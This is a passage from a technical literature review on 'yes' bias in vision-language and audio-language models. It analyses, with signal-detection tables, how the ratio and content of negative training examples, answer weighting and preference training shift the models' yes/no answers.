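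The ratio of "yes" to "no" answers may matter separately for each type of question. In the VQA data, it ranges from 49 for questions about clocks to 0.45 for questions about whether a man is standing, and models that saw only the questions learned to exploit such differences. Consistent with this, LLaVA-1.5-7B is close to neutral on POPE's random split, which asks simple questions about photographs from the same collection as VQA-v2, but it leans heavily towards "yes" when it has to check whether a caption fits, a task that VQA-v2 covers less directly.

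This reply fits the pattern, but it is too flexible to be very convincing yet. Without counts of yes and no answers for each type of question, its defenders can assume whatever ratio would explain a model's answers.

Training data may also encourage a wrong "yes" in a way that counting "yes" and "no" answers would not reveal. Li and colleagues took the photographs for their masked-object test from the models' training data, and found that models hallucinated more often on images they had seen in training. A model may have learned from a caption that a particular photograph contains a laptop, and still report the laptop when it is masked. Adding "no" answers about other photographs would not necessarily correct that.

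Even with complete counts, researchers would need reliable yes-rates to compare them with, and the published rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B vary widely. On HallusionBench, *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* reports that the model answers "yes" about 48 percentage points too often, while *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* reports an excess of 12 points.

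The way software reads the answer can make a difference of this size. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compared two rules for extracting a "yes" or "no" from the model's token scores, one using eight tokens and the other using two. On POPE's adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a yes-rate of 45% under the eight-token rule and 76% under the two-token rule. By the log-odds formula, those rates imply training ratios of about 0.7 and 4.5, even though the model and the 3,000 questions were the same.

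## Does changing the ratio change the answers?

Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples changes a model's answers, usually in the direction that the log-odds formula predicts. But the ratio that left the model unbiased was about 1:2 in one experiment and 8:1 in another, so something besides the ratio must also shift the criterion, by an amount that differs between models.

### How closely the criterion follows the ratio

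The LRV-Instruction paper covers the widest range of ratios. Liu and colleagues tuned a model on five mixtures of positive and negative instructions, then had it answer "yes" or "no" on their own evaluation set of 1,000 items. They worked with both MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, but in describing this experiment they don't specify which one they used or whether the five mixtures were the same size. The table's last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies. The implied ratio is the ratio at which the formula would give the observed criterion.

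| Positive to negative | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Criterion | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 97% | 5% | 0.24 | −1.76 | – |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 3.9 |
| 1:1 | 92% | 85% | 2.44 | −0.18 | 1.6 |
| 1:2 | 87% | 86% | 2.21 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| All negative | 10% | 98% | 0.77 | +1.67 | – |

When the training ratio falls by a factor of 4, from 2:1 to 1:2, the implied ratio falls by a factor of 3.7, which is very close to the prediction. But at each of the three mixed ratios, the model behaved as if its training data contained 1.5 to 2 times as many positives as it really did. This extra lean towards "yes" was about 0.6 in log-odds at all three ratios.

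The formula doesn't explain the rise in d′ from 1.64 at 2:1 to 2.44 at 1:1. With d′ at 1.64, a model with 92% recall would have had a specificity of about 60%, so most of the rise to 85% came from better discrimination. This fits the version of the claim in which the data contain too few statements that contradict the image.

The model may also have learned to identify the negative items by their wording. Liu and colleagues drew the test items at random from the same GPT-4 output as the training items, then checked them by hand and reworded some. GPT-4 had written the negatives in response to separate prompts, one of which asked for "misleading instructions with nonexistent elements". These negatives may have a recognisable style, which a model could use to reject them without using the image. On MME, which other researchers wrote, mPLUG-Owl had a recall of only 69% and a specificity of 78%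 after tuning on the full LRV-Instruction set, which is 45% negative. It therefore leaned slightly towards "no", whereas the evenly trained model in the table leaned slightly towards "yes".

A later experiment avoids this problem. In *Personalized Large Vision-Language Models*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2024) taught LLaVA to recognise a person from a single reference photograph and say whether that person appears in another picture. They left LLaVA unchanged and trained only small added modules that convert the reference photograph into tokens. They trained on 70,000 synthetic images of people from a collection of celebrity portraits, and tested on 354 real photographs from the internet showing 46 people. They varied the share of training questions whose answer was "yes".

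| Share with answer "yes" | Training ratio | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Criterion | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7 | 81.0% | 85.8% | 1.95 | +0.10 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 87.4% | 83.0% | 2.10 | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 89.5% | 82.1% | 2.17 | −0.17 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 91.7% | 75.5% | 2.08 | −0.35 | 2.1 |

Here d′ hardly changes and the criterion moves steadily towards "yes". The implied ratio stays close to the training ratio, although the log-odds move only about three quarters as far as the formula predicts. This is the clearest sign that answer frequency can shift the criterion by itself. The conditions were favourable, since the range of ratios was narrow and the training and test questions were of the same kind.

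### An even ratio that led to "no"

*SVIT* reports a very different result with an even ratio. Its developers tuned a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 80,000 items and tested it on MME's 2,374 questions, half of which have the answer "yes". With the original training ratio of 20 "yes" answers to one "no", the model answered "yes" 1,393 times and "no" 981 times. With a ratio of 8 to one, it gave the two answers about equally often. With equal numbers, it was very likely to answer "no" to any question.

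The table compares these results with the formula, first unmodified and then with a constant shift towards "no" of ln 8, or about 2.1, in log-odds. Each prediction gives the yes-rate at a d′ of 1 and then of 2.

| Training ratio | Observed yes-rate | Predicted | Predicted with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | over 99%, 84% | 79%, 61% |
| 8 | about 50% | 97%, 75% | 50%, 50% |
| 1 | very low | 50%, 50% | 3%, 25% |

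Without the shift, the formula fails at all three ratios. With the shift, its predictions are roughly right, though the result at a ratio of 20 fits a d′ of 2 and the result at a ratio of 1 fits a d′ of 1. The ratio therefore seems to have had about the effect the formula predicts, while something else pushed the model strongly towards "no".

The way the developers changed the ratio may be part of the explanation. They randomly dropped questions with the answer "yes" and kept the total at 80,000. If they refilled the set at random, the number of yes/no questions fell from 6,000 at a ratio of 20 to about 2,700 at 8 and about 600 at 1, while the number of "no" answers stayed near 300. Yes/no questions therefore made up less than 1% of the evenly trained model's data, and it may have learned little from them and kept whatever lean it already had. So few examples could also explain a lower d′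 at that ratio.

The earlier lean towards "no" could have come from the language model. Song and colleagues found that several text models favoured "no" when they didn't know the answer, though they did not test LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. If it did, the language model was reducing yes-bias here, and the skewed training answers were cancelling out that effect. *SVIT* doesn't give the model's yes-rate before tuning, which would help to settle this.

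Another possibility is that the model learned how often "yes" was right in GPT-4's conversations and only partly applied this to MME's questions. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) gives some support for this from image classification. A vision-language model tuned on many examples of some classes and few of others tends to neglect the rare ones, but a prompt different from the training prompt can recover them without retraining. The effect of an imbalance therefore seems to depend partly on whether the prompt uses the same wording as in training. This would make the ratio matter less on MME, but it wouldn't explain why the model favoured "no" once the ratio was even.

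Newer models can also overshoot towards "no", even when training doesn't involve changing the ratio. The models that Wadhawan and colleagues trained on preferences between answers ended up favouring "no", and the effect was strongest in a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

*SVIT* uses the ratio of 8 because it raised the total MME score from 1241.84 to 1329.77. MME adds accuracy and paired accuracy for each of its 14 subtasks, so a subtask is worth up to 200 points, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 50. Two subtasks account for most of the 88-point gain. The text translation score rose from exactly 50 to 97.5, which suggests that the model had been giving the same answer to every question in that subtask. The score for questions about whether an object exists rose from 90 to 120. Scores for posters, scenes, landmarks and artworks fell by 6 to 11 points each.

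More data helped more than a better ratio. When the developers trained on the whole training split of *SVIT* without balancing the answers, the total score reached 1399.66 and the score for object existence reached 185. A score of 185 requires an accuracy of at least 92.5%, so the model can't have had much yes-bias on those questions, even though the ratio was probably still close to 20. The formula allows for this if d′ was high. The developers also used a learning rate ten times lower for this run, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

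### Weighting the words "yes" and "no"

The share of "yes" answers in a training set can have little influence on how often the model says "yes". In the person-recognition study, 60% of the yes/no training questions had the answer "yes", but the model Pham and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss had a recall of 4.0% and a specificity of 96.0%. Its d′ was zero, so by the formula it should have answered "yes" every time, but it almost always answered "no".

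At first, LLaVA answered "no" to every question of this kind when it had no description of the person, which is sensible for a model that has no information about them. Training with the ordinary loss barely changed this.

Pham and colleagues blame the form of the training answers, which were full sentences such as "Yes, ⟨name⟩ is in this photo". Once the model has the first word, the others are easy to predict, so it can reduce its loss by learning the rest of the sentence without learning to recognise anyone. To fix this, they multiplied the loss on "yes" and "no" by a weight w and left the weight of the other words at 1. In a six-word answer, the first word then has w/(w + 5) of the total weight.

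| Weight w | First word's share | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0 | – |
| 5 | 50% | 80.2% | 79.1% | 1.66 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 67% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 1.99 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 75% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 2.15 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 80% | 89.5% | 82.1% | 2.17 | 1.4 |

The weight multiplies the loss on "yes" and "no" equally, so it leaves the training ratio unchanged, and the model still minimises its loss by learning the true frequency of each answer. The weight changes only how much the word "yes" or "no" counts in the loss compared with the rest of the answer. As the weight grows, d′ rises and the implied ratio moves from 1.0 towards the training ratio of 1.5. It looks as if the model learned to recognise people first, and only then learned how often the answer was "yes".

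The explanation about easy words is plausible but incomplete. Words that a model already predicts well contribute little to the loss, so the first word should soon dominate training even at a weight of 1. Also, half the training items were questions about a person's appearance. The answers to these questions contain no such deciding word, and training on them may have competed with the recognition task.

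Giving a weight v to only the "no" answers would change the effective ratio. The loss would then be smallest when the log-odds of "yes" were ln(Y:N) − ln v, as if the training set had v times as many "no" answers. A weight of 20 would cancel *SVIT*'s original skew without removing any questions.

These results make it harder to predict yes-bias by counting answers. A "yes" that is the whole training answer has far more influence than one at the start of a long sentence. Two datasets with the same ratio could therefore affect the criterion very differently, and within one dataset the short answers may have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

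### Negative examples without the word "no"

In experiments with sound, negative examples reduced yes-bias even though the training data contained no yes/no questions. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, connected a sound encoder to Llama-3.1-8B and trained only the adapter between them. A positive item asked for a description of the sounds in a recording. A negative item asked for examples of absent sounds, such as a car driving by, birds chirping or a dog barking. Kuan and Lee compared training on positive items alone with training on a set of the same size that was half negative, then asked the models whether particular sounds were present.

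They also tried combined items, each describing both present and absent sounds, and used half as many of these. For each kind of training data, they compared answers written by Llama itself with answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Training data | Writer | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Llama | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Half negative | Llama | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| Combined items | Llama | 61.7% | 74.5% |
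| Positive only | Gemini | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Half negative | Gemini | 80.0% | 52.6% |
| Combined items | Gemini | 38.7% | 62.1% |

The published scores imply that about half the correct answers were "yes". On that basis, the negatives written by Llama cut the false-alarm rate from about 58% to 36% while recall stayed at 91%, so the model became better at telling present sounds from absent ones. The negatives written by Gemini lowered the yes-rate even more, but d′, which measures that ability, stayed at about 0.2, so the model only said "no" more often. The same change in the share of negatives evidently does not always improve discrimination.

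The ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in the training data can't explain these results, because it was undefined throughout. The results also make it hard to attribute yes-bias to the language model alone. Kuan and Lee left their language model, Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged. In text-only tests by Song and colleagues, that model leaned strongly towards "no". But after the adapter was trained on descriptions of present sounds, the same model answered "yes" to most questions about sounds. Training only on descriptions of what is present may therefore be enough to create the bias.

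Yes-bias remains common in models that process sound. *HalluAudio* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio all answered "yes" too often to questions about both speech and environmental sounds, most of all when asked about the order or number of sounds.

### Why the best ratio differs

Suppose that a model's log-odds of "yes" are the sum of the evidence, ln(Y:N) and a further lean b, which is positive if it favours "yes". Let π be the share of test questions whose correct answer is "yes". The training ratio that minimises the cost of errors is then

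ln(best Y:N) = ln[π / (1 − π)] + ln[cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm] − b

On a balanced test where both errors count equally, only b remains, and the best ratio cancels it. By this reasoning, the ratio of 8 in *SVIT* cancelled a lean of about 2.1 towards "no". In the LRV-Instruction experiment, the criterion was almost neutral at 1:2 because the model had a small extra lean towards "yes". In the person-recognition study, the criterion would have been neutral at a ratio of about 0.8.

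The ratio that makes a model neutral isn't always the one that makes it most accurate. Liu and colleagues preferred 1:1 to 1:2 because recall was 5 points higher at 1:1 and specificity only 1 point lower. The criterion was slightly further from neutral, but d′ was higher.

The ratios in the studies also measure different things. *SVIT*'s ratio covers "yes" and "no" answers, while LRV-Instruction's covers positive and negative instructions, and 150,000 of those 400,000 instructions aren't questions. A positive instruction to write a short story about two elephants doesn't train the model to say "yes", so the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in the LRV-Instruction mixtures may have been quite different from the stated one. This difference could account for some of the lean that the formula leaves unexplained.

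Text-only research on refusals shows how the best ratio depends on the harm each error does. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents and should decline when the documents don't contain the answer. Its developers varied the share of training examples calling for a refusal from 10% to 30%, in steps of 2 points. They settled on 22%, or about 3.5 answerable questions for each refusal. With too few of these examples, the model made up answers, and above 26% it declined too many questions it could have answered. A bank more worried about invented answers than unnecessary refusals might reasonably choose a higher share.

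*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) found the same trade-off in general-knowledge questions. With the training set fixed at 20,000 items, raising the share of questions paired with an answer rather than "I don't know" increased both correct and incorrect answers. The effect was large on two test sets where the model did well and smaller on two others, so how much the ratio seems to matter can also depend on the test. In video, *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) trained Video-LLaVA on a balanced mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The tuned model scored 0.50 for excessive refusal, where lower is better, so balance doesn't guarantee that a model will answer when it should. However, declining to answer is different from answering "no", and a model can learn to do either without learning to do the other.

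The best ratio therefore gives little information about where yes-bias comes from. The ratio and the further lean b add together, so extra negatives would also offset a yes-bias that came from the language model or from misplaced attention. For this reason, the rise in specificity does not confirm, as Liu and colleagues concluded, that current models hallucinate because they lack negative instructions. The experiments show that the ratio can set the criterion. Whether it did so in a particular released model depends on what that model's training data contained.

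### What one run per ratio can show

The four image studies that varied the ratio report only one result for each setting. None reports repeating a run with a different random seed, which would change things like the order of the training examples, so we don't know how much results vary between runs at the same ratio.

The direction of the effect is still fairly secure. In the LRV-Instruction experiment, specificity rose at every step across the five mixtures. If the ratio had no effect, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. The four specificities in the person-recognition study also fell in the predicted order, which would have a 1 in 24 chance if the ratio had no effect. The largest differences, such as the rise in specificity from 50% to 85%, are also far too big to come from the choice of test questions.

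The evidence for a best ratio is much weaker. Pham and colleagues preferred 60% positives to 50% because average accuracy was 85.8% instead of 84.8%. But the two accuracies published for the 50% model average 85.2%, which reduces the gap to 0.6 points. Recall differed by 2.1 points, or about seven photographs on a test of this size.

The more recent *RSHallu* (2026) uses Qwen2-VL with satellite and aerial images. The paper expresses doubt that an even mixture would be best, since most questions in real use aren't misleading. It compares four ratios of normal to misleading questions while keeping the number of training items fixed. A larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, judges what share of the answers is free of hallucination.

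| Normal to misleading | Answers free of hallucination |
|---|---|
| 6:9 | 76.4% |
| 7:8 | 76.0% |
| 1:1 | 77.3% |
| 8:7 | 76.4% |

The even (1:1) mixture scored highest, but only 1.3 points separated the best and worst mixtures. The published rates imply a test of about 2,000 questions. If four equally good models were each tested on a separate sample of that size, the best and worst would typically differ by about 1.9 points by chance. These four models answered the same questions, which should reduce the chance differences somewhat, but the result still gives no good reason to prefer 1:1. All four mixtures did clearly better than the untuned model's 70.4%.

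*RSHallu* concludes that the ratio matters little. That may be true of the range it tested, from 0.67 to 1.14, but accuracy is a poor measure of mild bias. For an otherwise neutral model with a d′ of 2, moving from one end of that range to the other would raise the yes-rate by 6 or 7 percentage points but change accuracy by only about half a point. The paper reports no yes-rates for the four models.

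## Does the number of negative examples matter, or their content?

The content of negative examples can matter more than their number. In Kuan and Lee's sound experiments, negatives written by Llama improved discrimination, but the same share written by Gemini did not. In several image studies, researchers changed the content, wording or arrangement of the negatives but kept the ratio fixed, and some of the resulting differences were as large as those in the ratio experiments. In one study, two models were trained on the same questions and answers, yet one leaned toward answering yes and the other toward no.

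### Why content could matter

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formula for how much training rewards a model for using the image. They compare the best possible model that sees the image with the best possible model that sees only the question. The gap between their average losses is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the image V as well. The difference is the information the image adds. If this difference is close to zero, a model can ignore the image and still reach nearly the lowest possible loss.

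Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes/no question, so the second term is zero. If the answer is "yes" for a share p of the training images, the gap for that question is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). "Is there a clock", which has 98% "yes" answers in the original VQA data, has a gap of only 0.10. A question with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers has a gap of 0.69, the largest possible. A question about giraffes whose answer is always "no" has a gap of zero.

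Adding questions whose answer is always "no" might therefore make a model say "no" more often, but it wouldn't teach the model to check the picture. By this reasoning, the most useful negative example repeats a question from a positive example with an image that changes the answer, as in VQA-v2.

### The same questions with and without explanations

In *CIEM*, Hu and colleagues tuned InstructBLIP on about 1.5 million questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote from the captions of 110,000 photographs. The positive questions asked about things in the caption. The negative questions asked about things that resembled those in the caption, were easily confused with them or often appeared alongside them, such as a black cat when the caption mentioned a grey one. Each answer began with "yes" or "no" and then gave a reason. They also trained a version on answers without the reasons. They used two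 language models throughout, Vicuna-7B and FLAN-T5 XL, and tuned the same models on LLaVA's instruction data for comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the published recall and specificity.

| Language model | Further training | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 93.4% | 66.2% | 1.92 | −0.54 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA data | 93.9% | 61.9% | 1.85 | −0.62 |
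| Vicuna-7B | Bare answers | 44.2% | 96.9% | 1.72 | +1.01 |
| Vicuna-7B | Answers with reasons | 87.9% | 84.7% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | None | 93.3% | 53.7% | 1.59 | −0.70 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | LLaVA data | 93.8% | 52.2% | 1.59 | −0.74 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | Bare answers | 86.5% | 77.4% | 1.86 | −0.18 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | Answers with reasons | 91.8% | 74.5% | 2.05 | −0.37 |

The paper doesn't state the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in the training set, but it was probably close to 1, because the same method produced 1.07 positives for each negative in the test set. Whatever the ratio was, all four tuned versions were trained on the same questions, yet the ratios implied by the log-odds formula vary about twelvefold, from 0.18 for Vicuna with bare answers to 2.1 for FLAN-T5 with reasons.

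The bare answers made Vicuna slightly worse at telling true from false, so its 97% specificity came entirely from leaning towards "no". Its accuracy was 70%, but would have been about 81% with a neutral criterion. Answers with reasons made both language models better at telling true from false (a higher d′). They also brought Vicuna's criterion almost to neutral, but left FLAN-T5's slightly further towards "yes" than the bare answers did.

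The reasons probably helped because they describe the picture. In one example, the question is whether people are sitting on a beach, and the answer is no, there are only people standing. Pham and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in their person-recognition experiment, where a long answer distracted the model from its first word. But the rest of that answer only repeated the question, so it added no information. Neither result explains why answers without reasons pushed Vicuna far past neutral towards "no" but left FLAN-T5 just short of neutral. The difference may partly be chance, since each setting was run only once.

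Hu and colleagues read the high recall and low specificity in the comparison with LLaVA's data as a sign that existing instruction data introduce hallucination, in line with the usual explanation of yes-bias. But InstructBLIP already leaned towards "yes" before this tuning, and the LLaVA data moved its criterion by less than 0.1, so those data did not cause a strong lean in this case.

### Negatives taken from a model's own mistakes

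In *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, Hu and colleagues argue that the GPT-4-generated negatives in LRV-Instruction are often wasted on objects that few models would hallucinate, such as a giraffe in an indoor scene. The objects that models hallucinate also differ from one model to another. The 20 objects that MiniGPT-4 hallucinated most often had a 45% overlap with the top 20 for mPLUG-Owl. The absent objects that appeared most often in GPT-4's negatives had a 40% overlap with MiniGPT-4's list and a 20% overlap with mPLUG-Owl's.

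The method has the model describe a photograph, uses GPT-3.5 to list the objects and attributes in the description, and then runs an object detector to check which are in the photograph. Anything the detector can't find becomes the subject of a negative question. 2,000 photographs yielded 79,000 training items for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl.

They report accuracy and F1 on POPE. Because half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", recall equals F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1). The table uses this formula to calculate recall on the adversarial split.

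| Model | Further training | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 82% | 21% | 0.10 | −0.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 59% | 75% | 0.89 | +0.22 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Its own errors | 84% | 63% | 1.33 | −0.32 |
| mPLUG-Owl | None | 19% | 90% | 0.42 | +1.09 |
| mPLUG-Owl | LRV-Instruction | 45% | 78% | 0.63 | +0.45 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Its own errors | 73% | 54% | 0.69 | −0.26 |

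For MiniGPT-4, the targeted data improved discrimination much more than LRV-Instruction did. With no bias towards either answer, the model would have scored about 75% with the targeted data and 67% with LRV-Instruction. For mPLUG-Owl, F1 was 66% with the targeted data and 53% with LRV-Instruction, but nearly all of that difference came from a shift towards "yes", which raises F1. These figures are rough because the published scores imply that recall varied by as much as 24 points between the three POPE splits, even though the questions about present objects should be the same on all three.

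The untuned mPLUG-Owl also shows that a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can depend heavily on the test. It rejected 90% of absent objects on POPE's adversarial split but only 22% on the object-existence questions of the AMBER benchmark, where the published scores imply that every correct answer is "no". Targeted training raised the AMBER figure to 77%, and LRV-Instruction raised it to 49%. A test that asks only about absent objects can't show whether such a gain comes from getting better at telling absent objects from present ones or from a greater tendency to say "no".

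The targeted questions and POPE both draw on MSCOCO photographs, which is a problem for the main comparison. To address this, Hu and colleagues took images from LRV-Instruction and compared 1,000 original positives and 1,000 original negatives with the same numbers of targeted ones. The targeted set still gave better results on both POPE and AMBER. This is a well-designed test of content because it holds the images, the ratio and the number of items fixed. The only difference besides the choice of objects is that the targeted questions use POPE's template, "Is there a … in the image?" Part of the gain may therefore come from practice with that wording.

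### Leading questions in pairs

In *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a test from 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The positive question in each pair asks about something visible. The negative question contains a false assumption. For example, it might ask whether a picture shows a dog and its pups when the smaller animal is a cat. They report the share of pairs in which a model gets both questions right, and the misleading rate, which is how often a model gets the negative question wrong after correctly answering the positive one. These two numbers determine the model's accuracy on the positive questions.

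*Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* then trained the same small model on different datasets. Its supplement adds versions trained on only the positive examples or only the negative ones. The results below are for a subset of 300 pairs. A model that guessed at random among the four options would get both questions in a pair right about 6% of the time, although the paper lists 25%.

| Training data | Items | Positive questions right | Misleading rate | Both right |
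|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | 70% | 57.6% | 29.7% |
| LRV-Instruction | 340,000 | 73% | 58.9% | 30.0% |
| Direct answers, positives only | 24,000 | 78% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct answers, both | 48,000 | 75% | 63.3% | 27.7% |
| Four options, positives only | 24,000 | 75% | 63.7% | 27.3% |
| Four options, negatives only | 24,000 | 59% | 56.2% | 26.0% |
| Four options, both | 48,000 | 73% | 40.9% | 43.3% |

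Nearly half of LRV-Instruction's examples are negative, and it has seven times as many items as the paired set with four options, but training on it improved answers to leading questions much less. Training on the paired set also gave almost the same accuracy on positive questions as training on its positives alone. A model that had only become more likely to reject things would have lost accuracy on those questions, so this model seems to have become better at telling positive questions from negative ones.

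The paired set with direct answers failed, though it had the same number of negatives. This is probably because it taught the model contradictory things about the same picture. In the supplement's example, a positive item correctly says that a man in a kitchen is wearing a plaid shirt, while the matching negative item answers the same question with "a green hoodie". The four-option set also has some wrong answers, such as a negative item that counts one person where the positive item counts two.

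The successful set's advantage doesn't seem to depend on its multiple-choice format, which matches the test's. A model trained on an earlier set, with direct answers and no options, got both questions right in 42.3% of pairs. That earlier set had about 13 negatives for each positive, because GPT-4V produced them in that ratio when asked for negatives. The 1:13 ratio did about as well as a 1:1 ratio on leading questions but worse on ordinary yes/no questions, with an F1 of 71.6% against 79.6% on POPE and a score of 1,052 against 1,322 on MME's perception tasks. The log-odds formula would predict some loss of this kind, since such a ratio should push a model strongly towards "no".

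Training only on negative examples can leave a model unable to answer questions. With direct answers, a model trained this way scored exactly 500 on MME's ten perception tasks and 200 on its four cognition tasks, the same scores a model would get by giving the same answer to every question.

The arrangement of the negatives also seems to matter. The researchers added generated negatives to 24,000 conversations from LLaVA's data. Mixing the two sets raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 27.3% to 31.3%, while appending the negatives to the existing conversations lowered it to 21.3%. Appending one, two or four rounds of negative questions gave 26.3%, 24.7% and 28.0%, with no clear trend. With 300 pairs, differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

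Liu and colleagues also tuned five existing models on a larger paired set, and the misleading rate fell for all five. For two of them, lower accuracy on positive questions offset part of this gain. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 84% to 80%, and LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 72% to 67%. InternVL2-8B improved on both positive and negative questions, and the other two models hardly changed on the positive ones. The study doesn't compare the paired questions with the same questions unpaired, so it doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributes.

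### Reducing the bias without new "no" answers

He, Sun and colleagues concluded from images with objects removed that models get too little guidance about absence. The masked-object study by Li and colleagues shows that this guidance doesn't have to come from questions answered "no". They had each model caption images from its training data and collected the phrases that mentioned absent objects, such as "there is a chair". They then trained the model to make those phrases less likely, and also trained it on correct answers to preserve its other abilities. They changed only the output layer, which turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each possible word.

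Each cell below gives the value before and after this training, on their set of original and masked photographs. The recall figures after training are calculated from the published yes-rates and specificities.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 1.66 → 1.92 | −0.86 → +0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 1.88 → 1.91 | −0.52 → −0.11 |
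| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 94.2% → 91.6% | 2.77 → 2.80 | +0.19 → −0.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 2.54 → 2.72 | −0.50 → −0.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 1.97 → 2.34 | −0.62 → +0.13 |

The yes-bias nearly disappeared in all four models that had it, and most of the change was in the criterion. Qwen2-VL-2B, which had leaned slightly towards "no", moved back towards "yes", so the method doesn't simply push models towards "no". Why making invented phrases in captions less likely should affect yes/no answers this way is unclear. The models may have a general habit of asserting that things are present, which shows up in both tasks.

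Li and colleagues chose the output layer because simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors detected the missing object in about 95% of masked photographs, while the model's own answers were right for about 81%. They conclude that the output layer loses information. A bias towards "yes" would also produce some of this gap, since the classifiers learn their own threshold and wouldn't have that bias.

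### Preference training on hard negatives

Some researchers now put negatives into preference training. *HII-DPO* (2026), for example, studies how language bias leads models to invent things when they describe pictures with a prominent object removed. The clearest example involving yes-bias is VaPR, the preference set by Wadhawan and colleagues that turned a lean towards "yes" into a lean towards "no".

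VaPR has 30,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer comes from LLaVA's training data, and GPT-4o makes the rejected one by changing a detail, such as turning four planes into six. The two differ by about six words' worth of edits, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier preference sets. Keeping them similar matters because a model can otherwise learn to prefer an answer for its length or style. A model trained on one of the earlier sets very quickly learned to pick the preferred answer every time, which suggests it had found such a shortcut.

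The researchers also balanced the yes/no questions in VaPR, but the balance can't explain why the models ended up favouring "no". The training minimises

−ln σ(α[Δ(model) − Δ(original)])

where σ is the logistic function, α sets the strength, and Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Suppose that each rejected answer swaps "yes" and "no", and that training adds a constant s to the model's log-odds of "yes". This changes the bracket by +s when the right answer is "yes" and by −s when it is "no". With equal numbers of both, the average loss is lowest at s = 0. So balanced preference pairs leave an existing lean where it was, whereas ordinary training on balanced answers should remove it.

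The shift toward "no" must therefore have another cause, perhaps the many other pairs that train the model to reject false claims about a picture. That would resemble the result with invented phrases in captions, but nobody has tested it by leaving out either group of pairs.

A control in the same study shows that most of the improvement came from the rejected answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on NaturalBench from 14.9 to 13.7, while preference training raised it to 18.2. The same happened with all six models tuned in the study, including Qwen2.5-VL. The published comparison of "yes" and "no" answers covers only the original and the preference-trained models, so it doesn't show whether the balanced answers alone would have reduced the yes-bias.

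The number of pairs mattered less for weaker models. LLaVA-1.5 improved substantially with 3,000 pairs and gained less from each addition after that, while the Qwen models needed more pairs. Hard negatives had little effect on performance on simple questions about objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 85.4.

### Learning when not to answer

Ahmed and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of different kinds of negatives, though they trained a model to decline rather than answer "no". They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) or a wrong image of a different kind. Their main measure is the mirage rate, the share of questions with a blank or wrong image that the model answers as if the image supported the question. GPT-5.5 judges this from a caption of the image the model saw.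 An answer doesn't count as a mirage if it points out the problem or describes what a wrong image really shows.

| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Right image, but declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
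| Right and wrong of the same kind | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Right and wrong of a different kind | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| All four, wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
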